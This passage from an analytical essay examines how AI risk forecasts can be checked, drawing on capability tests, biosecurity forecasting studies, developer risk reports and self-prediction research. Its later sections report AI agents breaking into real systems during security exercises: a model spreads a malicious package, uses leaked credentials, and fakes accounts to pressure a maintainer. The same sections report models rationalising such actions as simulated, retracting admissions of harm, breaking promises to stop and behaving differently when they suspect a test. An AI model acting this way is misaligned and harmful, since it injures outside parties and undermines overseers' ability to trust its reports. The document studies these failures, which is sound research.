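Passing a fair test shows that a model can do the task, but failing shows only that it couldn't do it with the instructions, tools and time it was given. Someone with a better prompt or some extra training data might get a different result.

Testing a model only a few times can also miss a dangerous capability. If a model finds a working exploit in 2% of its attempts, a tester who lets it try ten times will see only failures about 82% of the time, while an attacker who lets it try 500 times will almost certainly get an exploit. The attacker can run each attempt to see which one worked. Someone with 500 different answers to a laboratory question can't check them as quickly, so repetition probably helps hackers more than it helps people trying to make a pathogen.

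Test results therefore give a lower bound on what a model can do, which makes the feedback on some forecasts one-sided. Suppose a model estimates a 10% chance that anybody could get it to carry out a particular attack. One successful attempt would settle the question, but failed attempts can't completely rule the attack out, because nobody has tried every approach. A model may also have reason to understate what it can do, for instance if a high score would delay its release.

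Failures are still evidence when skilled testers have worked hard to get the best out of a model, but a strong model may not fail often enough. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, tested Claude Mythos 5 before the model's release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR couldn't set the bound. METR said it would need more hard tasks to set one by testing alone.

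METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate cutting-edge research projects lasting several weeks. METR had seen the model misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, focus on poorly chosen measures of success. It also considered the abilities of earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. These are sensible grounds, but the conclusion is expert opinion rather than a test result.

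### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

Before Active Site had its results, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them. Thirty were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 were experts in biosecurity and 17 were experts in virology.

| Completed all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
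| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts ranked between the other two groups. Each group was small, so the ranking could be partly due to chance, although it held in more than three-quarters of the random resamples that Parry and colleagues drew from their data.

The virologists made the worst forecasts even though they knew the laboratory work best, possibly because they rarely see untrained people attempt it with almost no instructions and so had learned little about how often such people succeed. The superforecasters, who earned their title through scored predictions, did better. This fits the idea that feedback on forecasts matters more than knowledge of the subject, though one trial can't establish that.

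The median forecaster was about 5 points too high for people using only the internet and 22 points too high for people who also had language models. Forecasters therefore mostly overestimated how much the models would add, which is the second step in the chain from ability to harm.

Most respondents revised their expectations once they knew the results. They expected about 7% of the participants with language models to succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. Anyone who repeats the trial can score those forecasts. A series of such trials would let people, or models, become calibrated about how much language models help with laboratory work, though it would provide perhaps one or two outcomes a year.

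### Forecasts of an epidemic

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models had reached several specified abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test.

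Nobody will be able to tell from the events of 2028 which of these figures was better. The probability that the year passes without such an epidemic is 99.7% if the chance of one is 0.3%, and 98.5% if the chance is 1.5%. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take about 1,000 similar years without an epidemic to show that the annual chance was below 0.3%.

The experts did make one prediction that people could check early. Most thought models would not match the top team of virologists until after 2030, but later testing found that o3 had done so by April 2025.

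Experts therefore underestimated language models on the written test, while the 77 forecasters, in a different survey, overestimated them in the laboratory. Because the errors went in opposite directions, there is no typical error from the checkable steps that could be used to correct forecasts of an epidemic.

The trial's forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major outbreak in 2028, this time defined as one causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the respondents said 0.005% or less, and another quarter said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

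The 15 people who forecast the trial most accurately still disagreed widely about outbreaks. Their median forecast was 0.18%, and the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%. Two people can agree about how much a language model helps a novice but disagree about how many people want to cause an epidemic and how likely those people would be to succeed.

Three months later, Parry and colleagues gave 65 of the original 77 respondents the trial's results and asked them again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved much closer together, but the respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results, and people who copy one another can converge on a number that is badly wrong.

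Parry and colleagues also asked people to estimate the outbreak risk if a future trial had a different result. If 25% of the participants with language models succeeded and only 5% of the others did, the median estimate was 0.7%. A fivefold increase in novices' success would therefore about double the estimated risk. That seems reasonable if other obstacles stop most attempts, but nobody has ever checked against actual outcomes how much novices' success changes the risk.

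### Models as judges of their own danger

There is little direct evidence about how well models judge such risks. Models are overconfident on ordinary tasks and might overstate their dangerous abilities too, but their training may have taught them to describe themselves as harmless.

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article on the technology news site The Next Web, reports that Anthropic had a copy of Mythos 5 review a draft of the company's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model took 24 minutes and began by pointing out that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models.

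In its review, the model called the section on misalignment candid and largely faithful to the record, but made three criticisms. One part was more reassuring than the full record supported. A mechanism that the report relied on to keep certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some tests had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also removed all details of an incident that the model considered among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models were aligned. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them.

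Staff could look up whether the mechanism had failed, so criticisms of this kind can get quick feedback. Over many reports, a developer could measure how often a model's objections were correct. That record wouldn't show whether the model's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe was calibrated, and The Next Web mentions no such estimate.

Language models have also stood in for experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides nine kinds of cyberattack into steps and estimates how much AI increases the number of attackers, their success rate and the damage. A panel of human experts made some of the estimates, and language models acting as experts made others. Agreement between the two sets would show that models can imitate expert opinion, but expert opinion can be far wrong, as the virologists' forecasts of the laboratory trial were.

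Developers could easily get better evidence about the first step. They already run large numbers of hacking tests, so they could ask the model for its probability of success before each one and publish the calibration results. But Barkan and colleagues point out a danger in making a model better at predicting its own failures. A failed step can alert defenders to a cyberattack, so an agent that can predict which steps will fail is more useful to an attacker.

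### METR's reviews of Anthropic's ratings

Developers' judgments of release risk are better documented than models' judgments. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes situations as low. With misalignment, the model takes the attacker's place in the chain from ability to harm. The fourth question becomes whether the model itself would try to do something harmful, and the safeguards include monitoring what it does inside the company.

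Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case through a chain of claims, most of them given a probability in words. One claim is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Four other claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, how Anthropic trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic rates misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each of these grounds alone.

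Whether four such claims justify "very unlikely" depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each kind of evidence would look reassuring 20% of the time even if the model were badly misaligned. If the four are independent, all of them will mislead in only 0.16% of such cases (0.2⁴), but if they share a blind spot, that could rise to 20%. One possible shared blind spot, which Anthropic includes in its own list of limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

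In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

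A reassuring result is weak evidence of low risk if the method would probably have given the same result even if the risk were high. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and a method reports "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. After a report of "low", the chance that the risk is high falls only to 8.6%. If the method reported "low" in just 5% of high-risk cases, the chance would fall to 0.6%.

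METR's agreement with Anthropic is some evidence that Anthropic's judgment was right, but it is a second judgment rather than an outcome. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so an error in the company's evidence could have misled both METR and Anthropic. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says its conclusions didn't change during the process. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public report made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

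The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited also gets weaker as models improve. METR had already found in June that its hardest software tasks couldn't set an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has a similar problem because its clearest tests no longer detect gains in ability.

In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low". In November, after getting extensive non-public data, METR reviewed the corresponding section of the August report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

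It is easier to check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold than whether it will cause a catastrophe, because people can measure how much it speeds up research without waiting for a disaster. A threshold is therefore a good target for calibration as long as its definition stays fixed. According to The Next Web, Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons between the two reports, from AI that could "significantly help" people trying to cause harm to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but don't meet the new definition. A forecaster's record on the old threshold would therefore be weak evidence of how well she could predict the new one.

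### Behaviour before and after release

Some predictions about a release can be checked against what happens afterward. OpenAI's *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025) describes a way to estimate, before a new model is released, how often it will misbehave. Researchers take past conversations between users and an older model, have the new model write the next reply, and count the replies that show an unwanted behaviour. After the release, they can count the same behaviour in real conversations and see how close the estimate was.

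This works well for behaviour that is fairly common. Suppose the new model makes up a source in one reply out of 1,000. With 100,000 old conversations, the researchers would expect to see it about 100 times, give or take about 10. But if a behaviour occurs in one reply out of 10 million, there is a 99% chance they won't see it.

The comparison can also fail if people use a more capable model differently. They may give it longer tasks and more access to their computers, and their old conversations can't show how it will behave then. But the developer finds out within weeks and can correct the method and try again with the next model, which are good conditions for learning to be calibrated.

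Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to predict behaviour that is too rare to show up in a small test. For each question, they estimate the chance that an answer will show the unwanted behaviour, even if that chance is tiny, rather than asking once and counting the failures. They found that the highest of these chances rises predictably as the number of questions grows, so they can extend the trend from a small set to a much larger one.

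Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riskiest of 100 questions has a 0.01% chance of getting a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.05% chance. A developer who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would probably see no dangerous answers. But if the highest chance keeps rising fivefold for every tenfold increase in questions, it will reach about 1.25% among 100,000 questions and 6% among a million. (It can't rise fivefold forever, so a real forecast needs a curve that levels off below 100%.)

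Jones and colleagues' method could predict behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. Researchers can check such a forecast by asking the larger set of questions, and a model that made the same kind of forecast could learn from the results.

The method works only if the larger set contains the same kinds of question as the smaller one. If the test questions come from ordinary users, extending the trend can predict what happens when many more ordinary users ask questions, but not when a government laboratory spends a year looking for a way around the safeguards. The method also predicts dangerous answers, but it doesn't predict whether anyone manages to use them.

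### Near misses and incident records

Airliners crash too rarely for airlines to learn safety from crashes alone, so investigators also study near misses. The best argument that AI developers can do the same is that a catastrophe requires a series of safeguards to fail. If each one fails often enough for developers to measure its failure rate, they can multiply the rates to get the chance of a disaster that has never occurred.

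Suppose three safeguards must all fail before a user gets dangerous help, and each fails in one attempt out of 100. If the failures are independent, all three will fail in one attempt out of a million. A developer could estimate this rate from a few thousand tests of each safeguard, whereas observing complete failures directly would take millions of attempts. Near misses, in which only some of the safeguards fail, would also show which safeguard is weakest, which a single estimate of the overall risk wouldn't.

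This is a good argument, and incidents have already improved some judgments. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons didn't run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models, generated about 133 million exchanges there. Anthropic's February report had rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as very low without considering those platforms. After discovering the gap, the company raised its rating for that period to low.

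Anthropic did not need a disaster to learn that its February rating rested on a mistake. If it had waited for one, it would have gone on thinking its reasoning was sound. The company also cited incidents during hacking tests when it raised its rating for misalignment, although it said its arguments probably still supported "very low".

Multiplying the frequencies is wrong because protections that look separate can fail together, as two did in the same gap in the filters. One setting switched off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have flagged.

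A shared cause like this can account for most of the risk. Suppose that in the three-safeguard example, one in 10,000 attempts comes from someone who has found a setting that disables all three. The true rate of complete failure is then about 101 per million attempts instead of one. Testing each safeguard separately wouldn't reveal the difference, because each would still fail about ten times in 1,000 tests, and any failure caused by the setting would look like the others.

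Anthropic had to reconstruct the missing record by using Claude Sonnet 5 to scan everything people had written on the platforms during those months. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

That is reassuring about the transcripts the scan flagged. Checking a random sample of unflagged transcripts would not rule out a rare serious attempt. Even if staff read 3,000 of them and found nothing, there could still be up to about 133,000 dangerous exchanges by the 3/*n* rule.

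Records of attempts are also incomplete because they contain only the attempts that somebody detected. Amodei says Anthropic has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons, so the chance that someone tries is not negligible. But the people Anthropic blocked may have been the careless ones. Someone with training and patience could split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions, and the records might show nothing unusual.

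Developers can miss incidents that no one tried to conceal. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. The company found that set, which contained a fourth break-in, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

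Outsiders can learn only from the incidents that companies disclose. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue," But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* that OpenAI seems to have known for many months before the public did that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki. If companies disclose mild incidents quickly and embarrassing ones late, a model that learned from public records would underestimate how serious incidents tend to be.

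Incident records can calibrate judgments about common failures, such as how often a filter misses a dangerous request or an agent exceeds its permissions. They can also show that an estimate of catastrophic risk is too low, but they are much weaker evidence that it is too high, because a long record without serious attempts is to be expected whether nobody is trying or those trying know how to avoid notice.

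## A model's prediction of its own conduct in situations nobody has tested

An estimate of the risk from misalignment depends partly on the model's propensity to do something harmful if given the chance. A propensity is how often a model would act in a given way in a given kind of situation. A single success proves that a model is capable of something, but a single case is weak evidence of how often the model would do it.

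Testers find out whether a model can do something by asking it to and giving it all the help they can, but to find out whether it would, they have to provide an opportunity without asking.

A model may also behave well only because it lacks the ability to misbehave. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and GPT-5.5 in none. When Opus 5 held back, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so its rate might rise if attacking became easier.

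Any estimate of propensity also depends on the situations tested. In similar simulated exercises, Anthropic found that Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31% of runs. Anthropic counted more kinds of action there, such as faking an identity, and the model that ran the simulation was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. Neither 1% nor 31% measures how likely Opus 5 is to attack outsiders in general.

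If a developer can easily stage a situation, it can measure the model's behavior directly and doesn't need the model's prediction. A model's prediction of its own conduct would be most useful for situations that are impractical to stage, such as a months-long project involving many people or an emergency at a real power station. Other situations go untested because nobody thinks of them. Before the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within the permitted limits.

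These are also the situations that produce no outcomes to learn from. Researchers can score self-predictions only in situations they are able to stage.

### Nine tests of self-prediction

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied models' predictions of their own conduct using nine behavioural tests. These included tests of demographic bias, breaking an airline's policies under pressure from a customer, lying under pressure, and blackmail and similar acts. One test measured plain knowledge, for comparison. The twelve model entries were six small or mid-sized models and two versions each, with and without reasoning, of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

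Each test has several conditions. In the sycophancy test, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer after the user insists on a wrong one. The model predicts its rate for each subject, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 means no relation.

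This is closer to a measure of discrimination than of calibration. A model that understated every rate by 30 points could still score 1.

| Who predicts, and what they see | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model about itself, with its record in other conditions | 0.19 |
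| Claude Sonnet 4 about the model, with the same record | 0.28 |
| The model about itself, with the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, with the exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves (average), with the exact test items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour (average) | 0.53 |

Models predicted better when they had more information, but asking them about themselves did not detectably help. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance. When models could see the exact items, their predictions about themselves also matched other models' behaviour almost as well as their own (0.25 against 0.27).

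Models could fail at this because there is little to know. If they all behave alike, a description of AI agents in general is also the best description of each one. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the variation in behaviour was specific to each model, using

1 − (*r*/*c*)²,

where *r* is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and *c* is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements would allow. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.8, for instance, about 44% of the measurable variation is specific to the model. The estimated share was only about 4% for knowledge, since models find the same subjects hard, but it reached about 97% on the airline tests.

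In the airline test of forbidden actions, models' predictions of their own behaviour had a correlation of only 0.11 with what they did, even when they had seen the exact test items. This evidence is limited because the test had only seven conditions per model and the models saw only the opening of a long interaction. Results from single questions and answers are more reliable, and they also suggest that models predict their own behaviour poorly.

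Self-predictions made from the exact items added a little to what other models' behaviour already predicted (a partial correlation of 0.12), mainly on demographic bias and sycophancy. This could be due to slight self-knowledge, or the model may have noticed something in the items that was not reflected in the other models' average.

Models that saw only a description also understated their rates, by 19 points on average and by 42 points on a test of misuse under pressure. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, they gave rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the knowledge test they gave themselves higher rates than other agents, so this wasn't just a preference for low numbers. Blandfort and Pawar made the comparison with other agents after seeing the results, so it is more tentative than the rest.

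The study detected no improvement in larger models' self-reports. On the four tests that allowed a fair comparison, the most advanced models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with a margin of error too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned a general picture of AI assistants from text about them, and that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for tracking its own tendencies. A model's forecasts of task success may likewise reflect how hard a task looks in general rather than how hard it is for that model.

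The best predictor of how a model will behave in a situation is how other models behaved when tested in it. If nobody has tested any model in that situation, a developer can only ask the model for a prediction. Asking what AI agents in general would do gets an answer that is at least as accurate as asking the model what it would do itself, and less flattering.

### Training on a model's own record

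One remedy is to train a model on records of what it did, but this can also change what it does. When Blandfort and Pawar tried it with four models, each learned to predict the behaviour it had trained on, but that behaviour also changed. Suppose a model gives in to pushback 40% of the time, and its developer trains it to say "40%". If the same training lowers the true rate to 25%, the model's answer is accurate only for its behaviour before the training.

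The developer could measure the behaviour again, retrain the model and repeat until the model's prediction matched the measured rate. A forecast of server failures can similarly be adjusted until it is accurate even after people react to it. The process might take several rounds, each requiring a full set of behavioural tests.

The gains were also narrow. Models trained on their rates for whole conditions got better at predicting such rates from a description, but not from the exact test items. Their predictions of other behaviours did not improve broadly, which is the improvement a developer would need to learn about an untested situation.

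### Models that rate themselves as harmful

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion seven months earlier in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They used emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful in general. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect.

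At each stage, the models answered 320 provocative prompts ten times each. Another model graded the answers, and only the most harmful answer to each prompt counted. The models also rated themselves as harmless or harmful, without seeing examples of their behaviour. They did this in four ways. In one, they answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait.

| Scores from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful) | After harmful training | After corrective training |
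|---|---|---|
| Trivia models, measured | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia models, self-rating | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code models, measured | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code models, self-rating | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Before any of this training, the models' average harmfulness was about 0.07. Across all 15 versions, the rank correlation between measured and self-rated harmfulness was 0.79.

This may seem to contradict the 0.04 that Blandfort and Pawar found, but the two studies asked for different things. Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of a model that differed enormously, while Blandfort and Pawar compared situations for a single model. A report with the same amount of error will correlate much better with a large difference than with a small one. If true rates have a standard deviation of *s* and the reports add random error with a standard deviation of *e*, the correlation is

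*s* / √(*s*² + *e*²).

With *e* at 0.2, the correlation is 0.83 when *s* is 0.3 but only 0.24 when *s* is 0.05. A model could therefore detect that training had made it much more harmful without being able to identify which situations bring out the harm.

That would reconcile the two correlations, but it assumes that the self-ratings are based on introspection. A model that has learned to write like a villain may call itself harmful because a villain would write that, which is also why it insults people. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that the models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without introspection. Asking the harmful models to rate AI agents in general would help to settle this. If they rated all AI agents as harmful, their self-ratings would give no information specific to themselves.

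A developer could still use such ratings as a warning, whatever produces them, but they seem less suitable for checking whether corrective training worked. After such training, the trivia models' self-ratings fell by about three-quarters, but their measured harmfulness fell by only about two-fifths. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and a self-rating of 0.62 doesn't predict that 62% of answers will be harmful. But anyone who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the training worked much better than it did.

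Other research on introspection has produced mixed results. Vaugrante and colleagues cite experiments by Jan Betley and others in which models trained to make risky decisions or write insecure code could describe those habits. Felix Binder and others trained models to predict properties of their own answers to single prompts, and concluded that the models had privileged access to themselves. By contrast, Blandfort and Pawar cite a study in which ten models rarely did better than chance at recognising their own writing, although two other studies found that models could do so.

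Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation that reconciles Binder's result with their own. Whatever determines a model's answer to one prompt is present inside the model while it processes that prompt, so training can connect a report to it. To report how often it behaves a certain way across many situations, the model would have to have learned that rate as a fact about itself, because the rate isn't present inside it at any one moment. Ordinary training doesn't teach it the rate.

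### The break-ins during security tests

In 2026, Anthropic discovered four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems, all apparently security companies' scanners, installed the package. One scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the live database of the company that ran it. Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet was simulated, and it took the scanners for scripted parts of the exercise.

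In its first account, in July, Anthropic said that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In its September assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them. By then it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue the task.

Part of the evidence for this came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly judged the system to be real at only 1% of its actions. Some of that difference is reasonable, because Mythos 5 had read that the exercise was a simulation, which the copies hadn't, and a sensible judge would give that some weight.

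The results of editing the record are harder to explain innocently. Just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, Anthropic's researchers inserted stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model noted that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. The model abandoned its original route to PyPI only when the record stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

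Anthropic also asked for probabilities. At one point Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% without new evidence. Across many such exchanges, the model withdrew its admission of possible harm 56% of the time and stopped or limited what it was doing 7% of the time.

Better calibration would not have been enough here. Even a 5% chance of attacking strangers is a good reason to stop. A model that lowers its estimate when someone points this out is using the estimate to justify a decision it has already made.

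### Promises to stop

In another of the four incidents, an unreleased research model attacked several outside systems. Anthropic asked it 300 times whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It answered no 225 times, but in 210 of those answers it carried on with the task anyway, usually on the grounds that the target was simulated.

The model's prediction may still have been correct. When Anthropic inserted a statement that the environment was real into the model's reasoning, the model stopped attacking in every rerun. Without the insertion, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, even though it had just come across the name of a real company. The promise to stop was of little use because the model itself decided whether the environment was real.

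UK AISI had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026, during exercises in which UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

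Järviniemi and colleagues replayed this run in a simulation, adding more and more notes to Mythos 5's context suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually said, if asked, that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But it attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the notes also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

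Five of the six other models tested also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on how the question is worded. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Anthropic's experiments with reminders are consistent with this. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. When a developer asks a model what it would do, the model answers right after reading the question, but the conduct that matters may occur a thousand actions into a task.

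### Real situation or test

Predictions of conduct are even harder to check when a model behaves differently in tests. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested 21 AI agents in harmless-looking scenarios and found that the framing of a scenario's reality strongly affected how often the agents misbehaved.

A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid if they had real consequences, so a test will overstate how badly it behaves after release. A model that suspects someone is testing its alignment may behave better than usual, so the test will understate its bad behaviour. In UK AISI's simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, while Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2%. Anthropic's later models raised that possibility much more often and attacked far less,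 but Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

Arguably, training will make models bad at this judgment. Almost every opportunity to do serious harm that a model meets before release is staged, because developers can't put real people at risk to train it. The model will therefore learn that such opportunities are nearly always staged, even though many of those it meets after release will be real.

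Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 such situations in training are staged, and that the model detects a sign that is 100 times as likely in a real situation as in a staged one. The odds that the situation is real are then 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%. If nine in ten such situations are real after release, the same sign makes the odds 900 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. A model that still used the base rate from training would estimate 9%, even if it judged correctly how strongly the sign favors a real situation.

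Scoring the model's answers in staged cases would not correct the error. The right answer in a staged case is always "staged", so even a proper scoring rule would reward the model for giving that answer with complete confidence.

The arithmetic is sound, but the evidence that this happens to actual models is limited. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models say they are in a simulation even after release, as the argument implies. Anthropic found cases during Mythos 5's training in which the model excused a shortcut, such as making up a card's security details, by saying that its surroundings weren't real. These were only 0.5% of the training episodes Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning.

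The break-ins are weak evidence that the models were poorly calibrated. Anthropic found them by searching its records for runs that had reached the real internet, so any judgment in those runs that the internet was simulated had to be wrong. A perfectly calibrated model would look just as bad in a sample chosen this way, as in Dorst's example of the researcher who secretly removes the true statements. Anthropic had also told the models that they had no internet access, which would have misled a model whatever base rate it assumed.

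A wrong base rate also leaves much of the models' behaviour unexplained. Shortly after Mythos 5 decided to upload the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of its answers to follow-up questions. By the time it published the package, the figure had fallen close to zero, although a base rate learned in training would not change during a run. Mythos 5 was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm when the question was described as a private note (27% against 13%). In another of the incidents, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part.

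Enough evidence should also correct a bad initial estimate. If a model starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that its surroundings are real, and each independent sign is four times as likely in reality as in a simulation, five signs raise the chance to about 50% and ten raise it to 99.9%. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, so it had many chances to see such signs. But the signs are independent only if a simulation would have to fake each one separately. The research model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet, and a perfect replica would produce every sign that the real internet does. A model that initially assigns a high probability to being in a simulation is more likely to accept such a theory, and further signs then can't correct it.

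Anthropic could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause in training. It found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the problem, although those exercises were presumably staged too. So a high proportion of staged cases doesn't by itself make a model reason this badly, though it could still distort the model's estimate in less obvious cases.

Developers could test the argument directly, because they know which of a model's tasks are tests and which come from users. At random points in both kinds of task, they could ask the model how likely its actions are to have real effects, then compare its answers with the facts. They would have thousands of outcomes at once, though few from situations in which the model could do serious harm. Training the model on those outcomes would be riskier than using them only to check it, because a model that could reliably tell tests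 from real use could also behave well only in tests.

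## Judgments about consequences years ahead

A model that correctly judges that its surroundings are real still has to judge the consequences of its actions. Suppose a town council asks an AI system whether to build a tram line or a bypass. The system recommends the tram because it expects the town centre to have more jobs in 15 years if the tram is built.

Suppose an AI system advises a town in 2026 not to build a bypass, based on a forecast of jobs in 2041. The town can't check the forecast until then, when the system will have advised many other towns and its developer will probably have replaced it. Events that nobody can foresee, such as a pandemic or the closure of the town's largest employer, could also change the number of jobs in those fifteen years. And the job count won't show how many jobs the town would have had with a bypass.

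Of these problems, only the delay in getting the job count is strictly a lack of feedback. An unpredictable future limits discrimination but doesn't rule out calibration, as the example of the weather forecaster who always said 50% showed. The comparison with the bypass would still be missing even if the job count arrived tomorrow.

### Forecasts that resolve within months

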